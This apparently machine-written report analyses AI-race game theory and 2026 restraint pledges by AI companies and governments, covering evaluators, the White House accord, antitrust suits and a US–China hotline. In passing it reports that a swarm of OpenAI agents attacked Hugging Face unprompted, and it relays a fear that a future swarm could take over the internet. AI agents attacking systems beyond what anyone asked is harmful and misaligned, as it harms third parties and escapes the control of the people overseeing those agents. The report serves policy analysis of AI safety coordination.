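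### If a setback hit both players

In Domingos and Han's race, recklessness could hurt only a winner. The game would be different if it modeled a loss of control over AI, which could hurt everyone. In such a version, a setback to either player might wipe out both players' earnings, and tied winners might each run a separate risk.

At a maximum risk of 10 percent, a mutual race would then be worth 55 units to each player instead of 61. That is less than the 59 from mutual restraint, and a breakout would still bring 109, so the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. None of the three versions that people played was a prisoner's dilemma, at least for players who make the same choice throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how people would behave in the game most discussed in the theory of AI races.

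At 60 percent, the trust needed to hold back would fall from 68 to 46 percent, because joining a reckless rival would add to a danger that both players share. At 90 percent, staying just behind a reckless rival would no longer be safe, and would bring less than 2 units instead of 17. People might be more careful in such a game, or they might leave the caution to others, and the results for private risk don't show which.

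Companies also cannot see each other's progress after every move, as these players could, so they may be slower to reciprocate. And people who stand to lose a few pounds may treat a 90 percent risk more lightly than a board would treat a risk to its company or a government would treat a risk to its country.

None of these exercises let players bind themselves. Teams in Intelligence Rising could break the treaties they signed, and Payne's models faced no fixed penalty for ignoring their own statements about how they would respond if provoked. Domingos and Han suggest adding commitment, monitoring and coordinated slowdowns to later experiments. An experiment with a penalty for breaking a conditional pledge would test whether people who copy a rival's recklessness would also copy its restraint once they could rely on it.

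## What have companies and governments promised, and did rivals follow?

Since July 2026, AI companies and governments have made promises about restraint, most with no formal penalty for breaking them. The table compares the main ones.

| Promise | Whom it binds | Does it depend on rivals? | Can outsiders check it? | Cost of breaking it | Did others match it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter on pacing (July) | nobody | it asks for a joint slowdown | it asks for ways to check | none | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
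| Evaluators inside Anthropic (September) | Anthropic | no | yes, the evaluators can | embarrassment | OpenAI promised the same |
| White House accord (September) | six companies | no | auditors can, but need not publish | embarrassment | all six signed together |
| Planned US–China hotline (September) | both governments | it needs both | no | unclear | joint from the start |
| Anthropic's training delay (November) | Anthropic | no | the evaluators could | embarrassment | too early to tell |
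| Company safety frameworks | each company | sometimes | partly | small fines in California | at least twelve companies have one |

### An open letter and a first pledge

In late July, employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Semafor counted 1,224 signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research (quoted in Willison, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to stop now. Notebookcheck explains that they wanted a way for everyone to slow down together, and to check that everyone had, in case AI takes over the work of building AI.

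Employees don't set a company's pace, but the letter showed each lab that many people at rival labs wanted a joint slowdown. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed it as companies. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed with slowing down and argued that superintelligence shouldn't be "restricted to a few institutions".

The first company to promise something of its own was Anthropic, on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed three steps:

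1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

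Anthropic committed only to the first step, letting inspectors in, which doesn't slow a company down, and it did so whether or not anyone followed. The two steps that would slow it down both depend on other people. This is roughly what the theory recommends to a company that fears a prisoner's dilemma, because inspections make a later conditional pledge easier to believe.

Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) objects to the comparison, pointing out that bank supervisors have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. No similar penalties back up evaluators whom a company invites in. The evaluators could still warn rivals and the public, as long as the company doesn't control what they publish.

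### What the rivals said

The other companies replied the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes the four biggest labs as endorsing a slower pace within nine hours, but the replies differed a good deal in what they promised:

- **Elon Musk**, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. He promised nothing.
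- **Sam Altman** agreed an hour and a half later that "we need to pace the frontier". In the post that Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reproduces, he also said that OpenAI would bring in evaluators with employee-like access. He gave no date.
- **Demis Hassabis** wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but that the details needed working through.

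One rival matched Anthropic's only promise, and nobody promised to go slower. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026) noted that a coordinated slowdown has little precedent in this industry and that it was unclear how investors would view one.

Altman gave something up that weekend when he told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But an opportunist could also delay a share sale, and a company might have other reasons to wait. Anthropic went ahead with its own share sale, which Karpf takes as a sign that Amodei's worries had limits. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, puts the proceeds at $81 billion, the most any company has raised this way.

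David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". His dare is a reasonable test of sincerity but hard to pass, because in a prisoner's dilemma even a company that honestly wanted everyone to slow down would refuse to go first.

### An accord with no speed limit

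President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Gan, it asks each company for four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work
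3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies write that it "may make sense" to turn the layers into law over time. But Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

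Gan argues that the accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab with the same reasons to hurry. In the model of three competing labs described earlier, audits can make each lab safer at a given speed, but the labs then use some of that safety to go faster:

| | Computing power for capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Racing labs, 5% of computing power for safety | 50% | 75% |
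| Racing labs, 10% for safety | 59% | 68% |
| Racing labs, 25% for safety | 75% | 54% |
| Common rule on speed, 25% for safety | under 1% | 4% |

Audits might instead make safety research more productive. If it became 25 percent more productive and the labs kept the same pace, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But the labs would speed up, so the chance would fall only to 66 percent.

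The same numbers also support the accord. They show the risk falling from 75 to 54 percent, slightly below the 57 percent that one lab achieves in Gan's model by almost pausing on its own. But nothing in the accord requires companies to spend five times as much on safety, so the table shows the most that audits might achieve. Gan's model also leaves out how well the audits would work.

A second argument for the accord is that, because it did not address speed, it could include companies that would have refused a speed limit. Zuckerberg had opposed a slowdown in July, yet Meta signed. In Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), he stressed the several layers of auditing and the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended.

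Auditors could also check compliance if the companies later agreed on a limit. But the accord doesn't currently require anyone to publish what the auditors find, so it doesn't shorten the lag that makes secret racing tempting in Fudenberg and Koh's September model.

### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Many companies had already published frameworks that set out the safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. Some versions have contained a clause about rivals. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of the same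 period, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

These commitments are conditional, but they cover safeguards rather than speed. They resemble the strategy of the "enforcer" in Han and colleagues' model, which skips safety when the other developer refuses to sign. Each company could be right that it would add only a little risk, but this reasoning becomes dangerous when several companies use it, because one careless developer could release all the others from their safeguards.

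A company can also promise to slow down on the condition that its rivals do. An article in Lawfare quotes a market-leading company as expecting to "slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is the right promise for a stag hunt, but it is cautious. The company says only what it expects to do, and if every developer said the same, none would have promised to slow down first.

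Companies can rewrite these documents. According to the website *What the people building frontier AI actually said*, Anthropic has dropped its founding pledge never to train a model without safety guarantees. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes the documents slightly more binding. It requires large developers to publish a framework and lets the state fine them up to $1 million for a violation, including a failure to follow the framework. That fine is small compared with the roughly $81 billion Anthropic raised in its share sale.

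### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November Anthropic did something closer to what Sacks had asked for. It put off the main phase of training for its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, lists the other steps that the company announced:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse.
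- It is moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier.
- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to improve future models.

Anthropic wanted the time to protect the new model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, which the company said it would extend if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026) also quotes this passage in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

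Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much a delay hurts a lab. If one of three equal labs arrives six weeks late and the others carry on as before, its chance of winning commercial leadership falls from 33 to about 31 percent. The loss is real, but a company that meant to race later could bear it once. The estimate depends on how decisive Gan assumes a head start to be, and six weeks might matter more if AI can improve itself.

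The 14-day wait is shorter but more unusual, because unlike a delayed release it restricts the company's own research. If a company trained a new leading model every two months, it would have to rely on the previous one for just under a quarter of the time. Evaluators with employee-like access could see whether the company kept the rule. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

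In the same essay, Amodei asks Congress to require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing in general. Under the general pacing rule, a company could not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and companies that comply to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Such a law would bind every American developer at once, which is the main thing the voluntary promises lack.

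Amodei also thinks rivals come to copy good practices without any agreement. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few do, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". If he is right, a company's restraint raises the chance that its rivals will hold back too, the effect that matters most in the rule for choosing restraint.

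Setting an example may not get rivals to slow down. Applicants may like a practice that makes a company pleasant or admirable to work for, but a slower company may also be less exciting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that applicants might name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. His more basic objection is that if the method works best for the company in the lead, as Amodei says, then Anthropic has to race to set an example, and its racing pushes the others to race as well.

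### Is it legal to slow down together?

Competition law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, an agreement between companies. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, covers agreements that restrain trade but not decisions that companies make separately. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss their pace. Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver.

Both remarks are now evidence in a lawsuit. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies agreed to slow down at the expense of people who pay for AI subscriptions (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plaintiffs built the complaint from public statements. These include the posts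 of 12 September and, according to the commentator Vanderpool, the July letter, whose signatories mentioned "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

The suit may fail, because agreeing with an essay is not the same as agreeing to a plan. It still shows a legal risk for rivals in a stag hunt, who need to tell each other that they will hold back if the others do. A plaintiff can present those statements as an offer and its acceptance. An unconditional promise that a company makes alone is the safest in court, but in a prisoner's dilemma it is also the easiest for a rival to exploit.

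Lawyers disagree about how much antitrust law needs to change. The Lawfare article argues that antitrust uncertainty, both real and perceived, discourages labs from working together on safety, and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks companies have more room under existing law than the debate suggests. Most of the experts questioned for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Gan suggests that the law could treat standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output. An American waiver would not settle the matter abroad, and Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, points out that companies have nobody to ask for one in Europe.

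The waiver has political opponents too. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration used that term for the companies' request for a broad exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that the man proposing a slowdown runs the leading company.

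The models support part of this suspicion. With Gan's formulas, the common rule more than triples each lab's expected payoff compared with racing, because the labs are much more likely to survive. Even if racing carried only a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the rule would raise the payoff by about 19 percent. A company that cared only about profit would therefore want a joint slowdown too, so asking for one doesn't reveal a company's motives. The slowdown could still be good for others, since everyone benefits from avoiding a catastrophe.

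The critics have a stronger case about new competitors. Audits and evaluators cost a small company proportionally more than a large one, and could keep it out of the market. Gan's model can't measure that harm because it assumes a fixed number of labs. But it does imply that extra labs add to the danger, which leaves regulators with a choice between a more competitive industry and a safer one. A company that slows down alone is harder to accuse of protecting its market position, because it gives its rivals time to catch up.

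### Promises between governments

Amodei says that if American companies jointly slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Berkowitz saw no sign in September that anyone in China was having a similar change of mind. Amodei therefore wants the United States to seek an understanding with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. Those controls could lengthen the lead and so allow a longer slowdown, though they may also give China less reason to cooperate.

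The US and Chinese governments have so far agreed on little. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps to establish a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, according to a White House fact sheet that Amodei cites. A hotline would let one government tell the other that a runaway AI was an accident and not an attack, which could stop a false alarm from turning into a crisis. But it would not limit how fast either side develops AI or let either check what the other is building.

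A stronger agreement looks unlikely under President Trump. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026) reports that on 19 November he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". That position is compatible with the hotline, and perhaps with shared safety research, but hardly with a binding limit with inspections.

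Britain is trying a broader forum, the G20. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek what it calls a Manchester Compact. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the compact could in principle include the two countries that matter most. But it is still only a proposal, and its announced subjects don't include a limit on the speed of AI development.

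### Have the companies slowed down?

AI companies' releases have not visibly slowed since September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, about eight weeks after Amodei's first essay, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. The updates were also substantial. Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, and beat the earlier trend. On 29 November, the day before Anthropic announced its delay, Google DeepMind credited Gemini's latest leap to AI's ability to improve itself, the kind of progress whose speed Amodei wants to limit.

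The promises may still have had an effect. Companies begin work on a model months before they release it, so most of what came out in the autumn was probably under way before 12 September. Anthropic's delay affects a model that nobody outside the company would have seen until 2027. Since AI is speeding up AI research, a company could go slower than it otherwise would have and still go faster than it did last year. Amodei expected this and wrote that progress would "still seem fast".

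It would be just as hard to show that one company's restraint caused another's. Altman's pledge is the best candidate, because it came within hours and he said that OpenAI would "do the same". But he also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. Axios reported that he had already spoken in July of discussing the need to slow down. The attack on Hugging Face, the open letter and an approaching election had also put pressure on every lab. OpenAI might have invited evaluators in anyway.

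Anthropic's six-week delay will be a slightly better test, because a rival has to slow down somewhat to follow it. If OpenAI or Google also postpones a training run early in 2027, it may be following Anthropic, or it may be short of chips, worried about its own security or expecting a new law. If neither does, that might mean that rivals never copy restraint, or only that six weeks was too short a delay for them to notice or trust.
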